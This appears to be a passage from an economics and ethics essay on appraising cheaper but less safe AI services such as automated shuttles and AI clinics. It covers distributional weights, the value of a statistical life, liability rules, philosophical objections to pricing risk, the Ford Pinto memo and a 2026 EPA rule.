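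HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, lists the groups that may share the gain when a business becomes more productive: its workers, new recruits, suppliers, customers, creditors and shareholders, and the public sector. Suppose that in this case most of the money goes to passengers and owners.

| Group | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
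| Passengers, through lower fares | +$600 million |
| Owners, through higher profits | +$450 million |
| Taxpayers, through tax on those profits | +$100 million |
| Dismissed drivers | –$150 million |
| Pedestrians, 50 deaths at $14.2 million each | –$710 million |
| **Total** | **+$290 million** |

The project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test by $290 million, though nobody pays the pedestrians or their families anything.

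Competition largely determines how passengers and owners split the savings. If rival companies buy the same system, they will drive fares down, while a monopolist can keep most of the savings. Taxpayers may not gain at all, because the government loses the drivers' payroll taxes and may have to pay the drivers unemployment benefits.

The people who first receive the saving may not keep it. *Audit of Distributional Weight Analysis* (Ojeda-Cabral, Mackie and colleagues, 2023), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, notes that the benefits of a transport scheme can pass from its users to landowners. Cheap shuttles, for example, make nearby homes more attractive, so landlords can raise the rent. In *Advice on Guidance*, the economist Glenn Blomquist describes how researchers estimated who would gain from cleaner air in Los Angeles, allowing for changes in rents and for people moving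 house. In their estimates, households in the poorest of 103 school districts ended up worse off, even though their air was cleaner.

One person can also appear in several rows of the table. Suppose ten million people live near the routes, and each bears an extra 1 in 200,000 annual risk of death, valued at $71. Three million of them ride the shuttles and save $200 each on fares, for a net gain of $129 each. The other seven million lose $71 each. If the people who never ride are also the poorest, the project benefits better-off people at the expense of the poorest.

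### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

An extra $100 matters more to a family that is struggling with the rent than to a rich one. Distributional weights build this into the analysis. The usual formula is

weight = (median income / person's income)^*ε*

where *ε* measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, which the Trump administration withdrew, set *ε* at 1.4, so that a 1 percent rise in income makes an extra dollar worth about 1.4 percent less. A dollar gained or lost by someone with half the median income then counts as $2.64, and a dollar for someone with twice the median counts as 38 cents.

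Suppose the 50 victims come from households with half the median income, and everyone who shares the $1 billion saving has the median income. The result depends on whether analysts weight the victims' losses, and whether they value the victims' lives at the national figure or at what people with those incomes would pay for safety. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, the figure for each victim is $7.1 million.

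| Net result | VSL of $14.2 million for everyone | VSL of $7.1 million for these victims |
|---|---|---|
| All dollars count equally | +$290 million | +$645 million |
| Victims' dollars count 2.64 times | –$874 million | +$63 million |

American agencies use the top-left box. Hemel, in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* (2022), calls the top-right box "textbook" cost-benefit analysis. The top-right box is the most troubling of the four for this deployment, because moving the routes from average districts to poor ones would improve its result by $355 million.

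Hemel thinks the bottom-left box, which applies income weights to a uniform VSL, has no sound basis. Someone with half the median income would pay about $35.50 to avoid a 1 in 200,000 risk of death. Multiplying by her income weight of 2.64 turns this into a loss of $94 in a median earner's dollars. The uniform VSL has already raised her loss from $35.50 to $71, so weighting the $71 gives $187 and counts her low income twice.

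The double count can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose keeping the drivers would raise a poor passenger's fares by $60 a year and remove her 1 in 200,000 risk. By her own valuation, she would be $24.50 worse off. With a uniform VSL, the analysis counts an $11 gain, which the weight raises to $29. It therefore favours keeping the drivers, even though she would rather accept the risk than pay the higher fares.

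That is why the two adjustments have to be chosen together. Hemel's main example is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, as the Department of Transportation assumes when it updates its figure, the rule costs poorer people more than it benefits them, while richer people gain. With the same VSL for everyone, the result reverses.

*When All Lives Matter Equally* (Farrow 2021) shows that if people's own VSLs rise with income and the government uses one value for all, it has already applied income weights, with an *ε* equal to the income elasticity of the VSL. If that elasticity is also 1.4, each victim's own VSL is $5.4 million, the weight brings it back to $14.2 million, and the project's benefits again exceed its costs by the original $290 million. The final 2023 circular relied on this reasoning when it told agencies not to apply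 income weights to a uniform VSL.

But the wage studies that Viscusi and Aldy reviewed put the elasticity at only 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.55, each victim's own VSL is $9.7 million, the weighted harm is $1.28 billion, and the project fails by $280 million. The narrow pass in the bottom-right box therefore depends on the elasticity, and it also depends on *ε*. With the victims' VSL at $7.1 million, the project fails once *ε* exceeds about 1.5. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent review of the evidence. Across that range, the result goes from a gain of $184 million to a loss of $420 million.

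Weights can also reverse the decision without changing the value placed on the deaths. Suppose the owners have twice the median income and the drivers have half the median. The owners' gain of $450 million then counts as $171 million, and the drivers' loss of $150 million counts as $396 million. The weighted saving falls from $1 billion to $475 million, which is less than the $710 million of harm to pedestrians. On these figures, an agency following the withdrawn circular could have rejected the project mainly because of who received the savings.

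### The case against weights

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the final 2023 circular still required agencies to report unweighted results. But agencies could treat the weighted figure as their main estimate, unless it was less informative about the effect on welfare. Many economists opposed this. Several past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis wrote to the government in protest, and two of the draft's eight peer reviewers, Joseph Cordes and Glenn Blomquist, have since published their objections.

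Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, argues that a weighted total mixes the question of whether a policy produces more than it costs with the question of whether it treats people fairly. A reader who sees only a weighted loss of $235 million can't tell that the shuttles create $290 million of value but distribute it badly. He would show each group's gains and losses next to the unweighted total and let politicians decide how to weigh them.

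Blomquist doubts the theory behind the weights. A person may get less from each extra dollar as she grows richer, but it doesn't follow that a rich person gets less from a dollar than a different, poorer person does. He also cites evidence that unhappy people gain little happiness from extra money once their incomes are no longer low. Even so, these differences between people seem unlikely to cancel out the effect of income across millions of households. The formula is a rough guess about averages, but it is probably a better guess than giving every dollar the same weight.

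The practical objections are stronger. Agencies often don't know the incomes of the people a policy affects, and using an average income can give the wrong weight. If half the pedestrians have a quarter of the median income and the other half have three-quarters, their average income is half the median, which gives a weight of 2.6. But the average of their individual weights is 4.2, because the weight rises steeply at low incomes. Acland supports weighting and worked on the first American rule to use it, in 2024. He would keep weights between 0.2 and 5, though he admits that these limits are arbitrary. Without them, he warns, effects on the very poor could outweigh everyone else's.

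Many economists would rather use taxes to help the poor. Hemel points out that a president who wants more redistribution can use tax law and enforcement, which move money more directly than safety rules do. He prefers to leave both dollars and lives unweighted. His argument works well for the fares and profits in the shuttle case, since a tax on the owners could help poor households generally, but less well for pedestrians on particular streets, because an income tax can't single them out. Weighting the analysis wouldn't compensate those pedestrians either, although it may stop the project.

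The British Treasury uses weights more cautiously. *The Green Book* adjusts income for household size and sets *ε* at 1.3, which gives people with half the median income a weight of 2.5. Officials must always show the unweighted result too. The value of *ε* is not fully settled, since the Treasury uses 1.0 in *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which would give a weight of 2.

British transport officials have met the same double-counting problem when valuing travel time. Richer travellers will pay more to save an hour, so the Department for Transport uses average values that don't favour the places where they live. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues advise the department to work out what its "unweighted" values should be before weighting them.

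For the shuttle company, the table of winners and losers is more useful than any weighted total. An analyst can keep the uniform VSL, leave deaths unweighted, and use a sensitivity test to show how the result changes when weights apply to fares, profits and wages. In *Promoting equity through equitable risk tradeoffs* (2023), Kniesner and Viscusi also start from one VSL for all groups, and ask that any further adjustments account for the help a single VSL already gives some groups.

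### Measuring wellbeing instead of money

Matthew Adler, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich proposed a more thorough alternative in a 2014 paper, *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*. Instead of correcting sums of money afterwards, the analyst estimates each person's wellbeing with and without the project. In a simple version, a person's expected wellbeing is

*p* × *u*(*y*)

where *p* is her chance of surviving the year, *y* is her income, and *u*(*y*) is how good a year of life is at that income, with death counted as zero. Lower fares raise *y* and more dangerous streets lower *p*. One formula therefore sets the value of both her money and her safety, and the analyst can't adjust one and forget the other.

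The next choice is how to combine different people's wellbeing. A utilitarian simply adds it up, so a poor person's death counts slightly less than a rich person's, because wellbeing *u*(*y*) is lower at a lower income *y*. A prioritarian gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for example by adding up the logarithms of everyone's expected wellbeing. A small change in a person's chance of survival, *p*, then counts for 1/*p* per unit whatever her income, so rich and poor people in equal danger count equally, though an extra dollar still counts for more if she is poor.

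Nobody can observe *u*(*y*) directly, so the method needs more assumptions than a table of dollar amounts does. The simple version also conflicts with the wage evidence. It implies that the VSL rises with income faster than the value of a dollar falls, so if *ε* is 1.4, the income elasticity of the VSL should be above 1.4, more than twice what Viscusi and Aldy found. Either the model is too simple, or workers' pay is a poor guide to how income affects the value of safety.

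### Fair risks and unequal harm

A prioritarian also has to decide whether to compare people's prospects before anyone dies or their lives afterwards. Suppose the shuttles could cause their 50 extra deaths in either of two ways. They might expose all ten million residents to a 1 in 200,000 risk of death, or they might expose only 5,000 wheelchair users, whom the software often fails to recognize, to a 1 in 100 risk. The standard analysis counts $710 million of harm in both cases.

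Judged beforehand, spreading the risk evenly across residents is much fairer than concentrating it on wheelchair users. If the residents also shared the $1 billion saving equally, each would get $100 for bearing a risk worth $71, and most might reasonably accept. The wheelchair users would need far more than $100, and their risk is too large for the value of a statistical life (VSL) to price reliably. Judged afterwards, the two cases look alike, because in both 50 people are dead and everyone else has a little more money. Contractualist philosophers and cost-benefit analysts disagree about whether many small gains can justify those deaths.

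Average risk can fall while one group's risk rises, as with the city's cyclists. Suppose a later version of the software kills 30 people a year, ten fewer than the drivers did, but deaths among 100,000 wheelchair users rise from one a year to four. Each wheelchair user bears an extra risk of 3 in 100,000, valued at $426 a year, while everyone else becomes safer. The new version is clearly better overall, since it prevents $142 million of harm a year. Valued the same way, the added harm to wheelchair users comes to $42.6 million a year, so a fix that removed it would be worth buying at any price below that.

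### Cheap AI for poor people

The first customers of a less safe AI service are likely to be people who can't afford the human version. A low-income patient may prefer a cheap AI consultation to no consultation, or even to a nurse who costs four times as much. Banning the AI would take that choice away without giving her the nurse. In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2023) presents arguments for and against valuing her life the same as anyone else's. Supporters say that a uniform value respects people's equality and avoids insulting the poor. Other writers strongly object, and one reason is that some passengers would rather have lower fares than more safety.

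The choice to accept the risks of cheaper AI is harder to justify when someone else makes it for the patient. If a health service replaces nurses with AI only in poor districts and spends the savings elsewhere, patients in those districts bear the risk and other people get the money. A simple test is to let the district keep the savings and decide how to spend them. If its residents would use the money to hire the nurses back, the health service can't claim that it made the change for their benefit.

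Early users may also never receive the improvements that their use made possible. Poor patients might be harmed by the early version's mistakes, while richer patients switch to it only after its makers have learned from those mistakes how to make it safe. A company could partly make up for this by guaranteeing the improved version, at the old price, to the districts that used the early one.

A notorious World Bank memo shows where efficiency reasoning can lead. In December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, signed an internal memo arguing that the bank should encourage more polluting industry to move to poor countries. The memo measured the cost of ill health by lost earnings, so by that measure pollution did the least harm where wages were lowest. It also argued that the first units of pollution do less damage than later ones, and that demand for a clean environment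 rises steeply with income. It called the logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". After the memo leaked, Summers said it was meant ironically. Brazil's environment secretary, José Lutzenberger, replied that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane".

The memo's reasoning matches the top-right box of the shuttle table, where moving 50 deaths to a poor district halves the harm. With the weight of 2.64 on poor people's dollars, the same move would raise the harm from $710 million to $937 million. The memo's logic is therefore impeccable only if one assumes that a poor person's dollar counts the same as a rich person's.

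The memo also did not discuss payment. If a poor town understood the risks of a waste site, could refuse it, and received more money than its residents thought the risk was worth, both sides might gain. Those conditions are hard to meet, because the government that signs the contract may keep the money, and the people downwind may never hear about it. Sending a less safe AI system to a poor country raises the same questions about who agreed and who got paid. If the health ministry agreed to the system and kept the money, then patients, like the people downwind, would face a risk they had neither accepted nor been paid for.

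The memo ended with the fair point that people could use the usual moral objections against almost any proposal to free up trade. An objection based on payment and consent avoids this problem, because it applies to the waste site and the AI clinic but not to every trade between rich and poor.

### Can liability make the compensation real?

Liability law can make the winners actually pay the losers, and it also changes what a company chooses to do.

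Suppose the shuttle company could prevent 30 of the 50 extra deaths by hiring remote supervisors for $200 million a year. That is well worth doing, since 30 deaths count as $426 million of harm. Suppose also that the company already pays the same damages for each of the 40 people its drivers kill, so only the extra deaths affect its decision. The table shows how much of the company's $1.15 billion would be left for owners, passengers and taxpayers.

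| Damages per death | Left without supervisors | Left with supervisors | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,150 million | $950 million | Automates without them |
| $1.6 million | $1,070 million | $918 million | Automates without them |
| $14.2 million | $440 million | $666 million | Automates and hires them |

If the company has to pay full damages, it still automates, but it also buys the precaution, which saves 30 lives a year and raises society's net gain from $290 million to $516 million. Fares still fall, though by less. Full damages would stop a deployment if the saving were smaller than the harm. The private company that saved $1 an hour while causing $2 of harm bought its system only because it expected to pay 50 cents in damages.

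The supervisors save more money than they cost once damages exceed about $6.7 million per death, and American damages are often far lower. Wrongful-death law mainly compensates survivors for lost income, services and companionship. Most states award nothing for the value the victim placed on her own life. The $1.6 million in the table is the economic cost of an average road death, and a claim for a retired or low-paid pedestrian may be worth much less. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks also tied its payments partly to earnings, and families received between $250,000 and about $7 million.

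When damages for a death depend on the victim's earnings, companies have an incentive to place the greatest risks on poor people, which is the logic the Summers memo applied to toxic waste. If a company expects to pay $800,000 for killing a poor pedestrian and $3 million for killing a rich one, it saves money by running its least tested shuttles in poor districts. Using a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) in the government's analysis doesn't change this incentive.

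Some companies can't pay even modest damages. Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, analysed this problem in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a fleet-wide fault would kill 200 people and do $2.84 billion of harm. A company with $300 million in assets has no more to lose from that disaster than from one that does $300 million of harm. If the fault has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $28.4 million, but the company expects to pay only $3 million, so it won't spend $5 million to remove the fault. A regulator can require companies to carry enough insurance to cover the full harm, and insurers will then charge more for dangerous software.

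Victims may also struggle to prove their case. Under negligence law, a family must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which may require experts to examine millions of lines of code. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the family must still prove that the system caused the death.

In medicine, it can be hard to identify who was harmed by a switch to AI. Suppose an AI system misses six fatal tumours, and radiologists would have missed four of the same six. Two patients die because of the switch, but nobody can say which two. For each patient, there is only a one in three chance that a radiologist would have found the tumour. Courts usually require claimants to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, so all six families could lose, and the hospital would then pay nothing for the two deaths even though they are evident from its own statistics.

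Some laws make it easier to claim compensation. In Britain, a 2018 act requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to pay people injured by the vehicle while it was driving itself, without proof that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

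Strict liability for AI can make a company pay more after it switches to a safer system if human workers are judged under negligence. Suppose an automated shuttle service kills 30 people where human drivers would kill 40, and the drivers are legally at fault in half of those deaths. At $14.2 million a death, the company pays $284 million under negligence if it employs drivers and $426 million under strict liability if it automates. Automating therefore adds $142 million to its liability, even though ten fewer people die.

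In a 2018 article, *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed that if a supplier can show its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system's conduct under negligence, as they would a person's. Otherwise the supplier would remain strictly liable. The rule suits AI that is cheaper but less safe, because a shuttle that kills 90 people would never qualify for the negligence standard. The rule's weakness is that a victim's family gets nothing when a safe system kills someone without negligence, even though the company has profited from replacing the driver.

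Shavell's own proposal, by contrast, would not compensate victims. His 2020 article, *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers crashes between two automated cars. Under ordinary strict liability, each side pays for the other's losses, so neither bears the full cost of the crash. He would make each side pay the total loss to the state. This would give both a strong reason to prevent crashes, but victims would need their own insurance.

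Separating what a company pays from what a family receives could also deal with low damages. A shuttle company might pay $14.2 million for each death. The family would receive compensation for its full financial loss and its grief, and the state would take the rest. The company would then have the right incentive wherever it ran its shuttles, and courts wouldn't have to pretend that a VSL measures what a family has lost.

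The government could instead charge the company for risk in advance. A fee of $7.10 an hour would raise $710 million, enough to pay each of the ten million residents $71 a year. That would compensate everyone in danger, including people the shuttles never hit, though a bereaved family would get no more than its neighbours. Setting the fee would also require a reliable estimate of the risk, whereas damages depend on the deaths that actually happen.

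None of these schemes pays the drivers, because American courts generally do not compensate people for being dismissed in favor of a cheaper machine. If the company without supervisors paid $710 million for the extra deaths and $150 million to the drivers, it would still have $290 million a year to divide among its owners, passengers and taxpayers.

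## Objections to putting a price on risks to life

Even if the shuttle company paid in full for the pedestrians' deaths and the drivers' lost wages, many people would think it had done something wrong. Some believe that money can't measure the value of a life. Others believe that the pedestrians had a right the company couldn't buy, or that no number of cheap fares justifies letting someone die.

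### Lives and money on one scale

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use a tool, respect a stranger and love a friend. Her case against pricing safety runs roughly as follows:

1. A price properly measures the value of commodities, which people may use as they like and swap for something better.
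2. People's lives are not commodities, and treating them as commodities is a failure of respect.
3. A price on deaths therefore doesn't measure what is bad about causing them, and an analysis that relies on one can rank the options wrongly.

Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no single scale measures the value of both. Anderson thinks life and money are incommensurable, and that this undermines the use of wages to price risks to life. A miner who takes a dangerous job to feed his children is meeting a responsibility to them, so his pay doesn't reveal how much he values his own life.

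In his 1981 critique *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Steven Kelman adds that putting a price on something can make people value it less. He compares the method to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. People protect what they value most by declaring it "not for sale", and pricing it can lead them to reconsider. Kelman also thinks people may want public decisions to show more care for life than they show themselves. Someone who drives too fast to work can sincerely want the government to value road safety more than her own driving suggests she does.

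Anderson's argument is strongest against the idea that a person is worth $14.2 million. But the value of a statistical life (VSL) puts a price only on small risks, and people trade those for money without disrespecting life. A mother who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of death to save $15, and spends the money on shoes for her daughter, hasn't treated her life as a commodity.

Refusing to use any price can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a city spends $50 million to prevent one death on its buses and turns down ten road crossings that cost $5 million each and would each prevent one death. Spending the bus money on the crossings would save ten people instead of one. The comparison is between lives and lives, so it holds even if money and lives have no common scale.

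Defenders of pricing risks to life often say that regulators already do it. If regulators spend $1 billion to save 100 people, they "in effect" value each life at $10 million or more. Kelman answers that the figure played no part in the decision and only describes it afterwards. He is right about how the regulators reasoned, but the city with the ten crossings could have saved nine more people whatever its officials had in mind.

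The law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, accepts part of Anderson's view. He wrote in the 1990s that no single scale captures all the ways people value things, but he supports cost-benefit analysis as a practical way to find out what a policy will do. On that view, an analyst should treat the dollar total as one piece of evidence and report the number of deaths beside it.

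### A right not to be endangered

Kelman imagines police who can't catch any thieves, so they frame an innocent man to deter theft. If the thefts this prevents would have caused more suffering than the man endures, the benefits of framing him exceed the costs. Kelman concludes that some acts are wrong even when their benefits exceed their costs, because they violate a right or a duty.

Lisa Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, applies the idea to regulation. The law doesn't let a man shoot someone merely because the death is worth $10 million to him and analysts value a life at less. Yet regulators may let a company go on causing deaths if preventing them would cost too much. Her argument has four steps:

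1. People have a right that others not kill them, whatever the killer would gain.
2. A company whose activities kill people is also killing them, even if it can't say who they will be.
3. Not knowing the victims' names doesn't weaken their rights.
4. So a company may not cause deaths merely because avoiding them is expensive.

Economists usually resist the third step, saying that the value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only to unidentified, "statistical" lives. Heinzerling replies with the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, when somebody put cyanide in painkiller capsules. The public response was enormous, even though nobody knew who would swallow the next poisoned capsule. Yet city dwellers walk past homeless people whose faces they can see. She suspects that people help the victims they identify *with*, which is a poor basis for deciding who has rights.

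She also considers the claim that courts price lives when they award damages for wrongful death. She replies that a court has to choose between awarding money and leaving the family with nothing, whereas a regulator who prices a death in advance is deciding whether to let it happen.

Heinzerling is convincing about names, but the size of each person's risk is a separate matter. The gunman's victim faces near-certain death, while the automated shuttles expose each of ten million residents to an extra risk of 1 in 200,000, which many would accept for $100. If people had a right against every risk of that size, the city would also have to stop its human drivers, who kill 40 people a year. A workable right can cover only unreasonable risks, and it is hard to say which risks are unreasonable without asking what it would cost to avoid them. Kelman allows for this, since in the versions of rights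 theory he finds most convincing, rights are not absolute and doing good is itself a duty to be weighed against the others.

The objection keeps its force for people who get nothing in return, such as the cyclist who never rides the shuttle.

### Political choices inside the numbers

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis disguises political decisions as technical ones. The result depends on the discount rate, whose willingness to pay counts, and which harms receive a price. Citizens should be able to contest these value judgments, but analysts make them in long documents that few citizens can follow, and the final total looks neutral.

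In the shuttle examples, a system that saved $3 an hour passed or failed depending on whether the analyst compared it with an average driver or a careful one. The people who make such choices seldom bear the consequences. In *The Value of a Statistical Life: From Skin in the Game to Vision Zero*, Michael Duff (2025) objects that economists weigh the dangers that workers face on the job. He asks whether people without "skin in the game" should judge the answers.

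Sunstein's essay *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* replies that defenders of the method expect decisions made without it to rest on dogma, intuition, political preference and the power of interest groups. These also involve value judgments, which are harder for critics to identify. Critics can challenge a published discount rate of 7 percent more easily than an official's unexplained feeling that a shuttle is "safe enough".

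Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore make a more tactical reply in *Retaking Rationality* (2008). They think environmental groups were wrong to boycott cost-benefit analysis, because that left industry to shape it. They also argue that better analysis can correct many of the method's biases against regulation. Experience supports them. Stuart Shapiro, quoted in *The Peak of Trump's Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation*, says that the method came to support stricter rules as economists got better at measuring benefits.

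In the early 1980s the Reagan White House blocked a rule requiring labels on dangerous chemicals at work because its costs appeared to exceed its benefits. The safety agency had valued each death at the worker's lost earnings. W. Kip Viscusi reanalysed the rule using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which was far higher, and found that the benefits exceeded the costs. The government then issued the rule.

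Ackerman and Heinzerling are therefore right that the numbers contain political choices, but removing the numbers wouldn't necessarily open those choices to citizens. Publishing the assumptions behind the numbers would do more. Their objection is more troubling for private AI deployments, where a company can choose every assumption without publishing any of them.

### Can many small savings outweigh a death?

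Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains across people without limit, so a large enough number of tiny savings can justify any harm. T.M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the best-known counterexample. In it, a man named Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits until it ends.

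Suppose each viewer would pay $1 to avoid the interruption, and Jones would need $5 million to put up with another hour of shocks. On a cost-benefit calculation, the station should rescue him if four million people are watching and leave him there if six million are. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many are watching. The reasoning is as follows:

1. An act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.
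2. Each person can object only on her own behalf. Nobody experiences the combined disappointment of six million viewers.
3. Jones's objection to waiting is much stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing 15 minutes of football.
4. So the station must rescue him.

The argument seems very strong when applied to the shuttles. Three million riders each save $200 a year, but 50 pedestrians die, and no rider's $200 compares with a pedestrian's life.

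In a 1997 article, *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross argued against the view that no number of minor harms can be worse than a death. One death seems less bad than a great many people losing their legs, which seems less bad than a vastly larger number losing a finger, and so on down to mild headaches. If every comparison is right and "worse than" is transitive, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who denies this has to reject one of the comparisons or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross also points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept the extra deaths for the sake of convenience.

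Other philosophers look for a middle position. Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2014 that smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. On this view, preventing many cases of paralysis could outweigh preventing one death, but preventing any number of headaches could not.

Under the middle position, unlike in cost-benefit analysis, it matters how a hospital uses the money it saves with a slightly less accurate scan reader. If the money pays for heart operations that save more patients than the reader's errors kill, lives are at stake on both sides, and even Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally serious harms. If the money instead goes to slightly higher dividends for a million shareholders, no shareholder has a claim that competes with a patient's life.

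### Prospects beforehand and harm afterwards

Jones is already suffering when the station has to decide, whereas an AI service usually imposes a small risk on many people, and nobody knows in advance who will die. Scanlon notes that society builds television towers although some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, and few people think that wrong. To explain why the cases differ, one has to decide whether a person's objection depends on her prospects beforehand or on the harm that results.

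Suppose one million patients switch from a nurse to a cheap AI service. Each saves $60 and takes on an extra 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which is valued at $28.40. About two of them are likely to die as a result.

The switch is easy to justify if it is judged by each patient's prospects, because each has an expected gain of $31.60. Johann Frick defended this approach in a 2015 article, *Contractualism and Social Risk*. One reason for it is that the million decisions can be made one at a time. If it is right to offer the service to one patient because it is a good bet for her, it is hard to see why the same offer would be wrong for the next patient, or for the millionth.

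Judged by results, two people have died so that others could each save $60. The chance that at least one patient dies is 86 percent, so the main uncertainty is who it will be. If the clinic knew the two names in advance, nobody would let it go ahead, and not knowing them seems a strange reason to accept the deaths.

The table shows three versions of the service. In each, society saves $60 million, two patients are likely to die, and the cost-benefit gain is $31.6 million.

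| Version of the service | Judged by prospects | Judged by results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients keep the saving and share the risk equally | Every patient gains $31.60 | Two patients die so that others save $60 each |
| The clinic keeps the saving and patients share the risk equally | Every patient loses $28.40 | Two patients die for the clinic's profit |
| Patients keep the saving, but all the risk falls on 200 people with a rare condition | 200 patients bear a 1 in 100 risk of death for $60 | Two patients die so that others save $60 each |

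Judging by results would allow the clinic to offer the service to a handful of patients, who would almost certainly all survive, but not to a million. It would also rule out nearly any convenience that enough people use, including the human-driven bus. Judging by prospects avoids these problems and still rightly separates the first version from the other two.

Its weakness is that prospects depend on what people know. If nobody knows which 200 patients have the rare condition, each of the million faces a 1 in 500,000 risk as far as anyone can tell, and the third version looks the same as the first. One question on a form might identify those patients, but a clinic that never asks it could claim that the service was a good bet for everyone. Prospects are a fair basis for judging the service only if the clinic has made a reasonable effort to find out who is in danger.

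### The Ford Pinto

The most famous case of a company pricing deaths also shows why companies might prefer not to investigate. In 1973 two Ford employees, E.S. Grush and C.S. Saunby, calculated whether it was worth modifying vehicles to leak less fuel in a crash.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
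| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the modification** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicized the memo in an exposé of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. The story became that Ford had let Pinto owners burn to save $11 a car. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager badly burned in a Pinto. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

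The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, in response to a proposed standard. It covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer, not just the Pinto, and it concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end crashes. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own figure for a death. The jury never saw the memo, because the judge excluded it. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall safety record was about average for a small car, though its record on fires after rear-end crashes was worse than average.

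Evidence at the trial supports part of the popular story. It indicated that Ford knew of cheap changes that would have made the Pinto's tank safer and didn't make them. But the memo is better evidence against pricing lives too low than against pricing them at all. Prices have risen about sevenfold since 1973, so the modification in the memo would cost roughly $1 billion today. At a VSL of $14.2 million, preventing the 180 deaths alone would be worth nearly $2.6 billion, so the modification would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

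Viscusi tested how jurors react to companies that put a price on risks to life in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service accounts of a car company that had declined to make a safety improvement. Participants were harsher on the company if it had analysed the costs and benefits first. Using a higher value for each life tended to raise the damages, perhaps because jurors took the larger number as a starting point for the award.

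The jurors' reaction has some logic. The law usually treats causing harm knowingly as worse than causing it carelessly, and a memo is proof of knowledge. But treating companies more harshly for what they know gives them a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a shuttle company commissions a study of ten possible precautions. It adopts six and rejects the other four, which would cost $100 million for each death prevented. The six precautions make the public safer, but after the next crash a lawyer can use the study to show that the company knowingly rejected the other four. If the company had never commissioned the study, it would have adopted none of the precautions and there would be no study to use against it.

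An AI company that measures how often its system makes fatal mistakes takes the same legal risk. Viscusi has proposed shielding companies from punitive damages if they use the government's value of a statistical life in their safety decisions. That would remove much of companies' reason to avoid such analysis, but a company could still qualify by using that value with far too low an estimate of deaths. The shield would also need to depend on honest testing.

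### An agency stops pricing lives

In January 2026, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone when it issued a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help form both pollutants, which are linked to early death. Opponents of pricing had long recommended something close to the EPA's change.

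EPA (2026) cited uncertainty as its reason for no longer putting dollar values on the benefits of reducing pollution. It said its earlier estimates had offered "a false sense of precision", especially where the air was already fairly clean. They also used a national average benefit for each ton of pollution, although a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. The agency would keep counting tons of emissions and return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in its models.

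The same analysis put industry's savings in dollars. The rule tightened the limits for some turbines and loosened them for one large, efficient type. The agency estimated that the savings would exceed the cost of the tighter limits by $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate. To calculate this, it had to guess how many of the large turbines companies would build, how often they would run over 30 years and what gas would cost. It described the extra pollution from those turbines only in words, as a "disbenefit".

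The agency could have done a break-even calculation. On its figures, each large turbine saves about $22 million over its life. At $14.2 million per death, the turbine's extra pollution would cancel that saving if it killed 1.6 people in 30 years. The agency could have asked its scientists whether that many deaths were likely.

Viscusi called the zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" in an email to Matthew Daly of the Associated Press. If the agency stops measuring risks to life this way, he warned, "it will undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations". The agency's spokeswoman replied that not monetizing the effects on health doesn't mean ignoring them. ABC News (2026) quoted the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, as saying it would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits.

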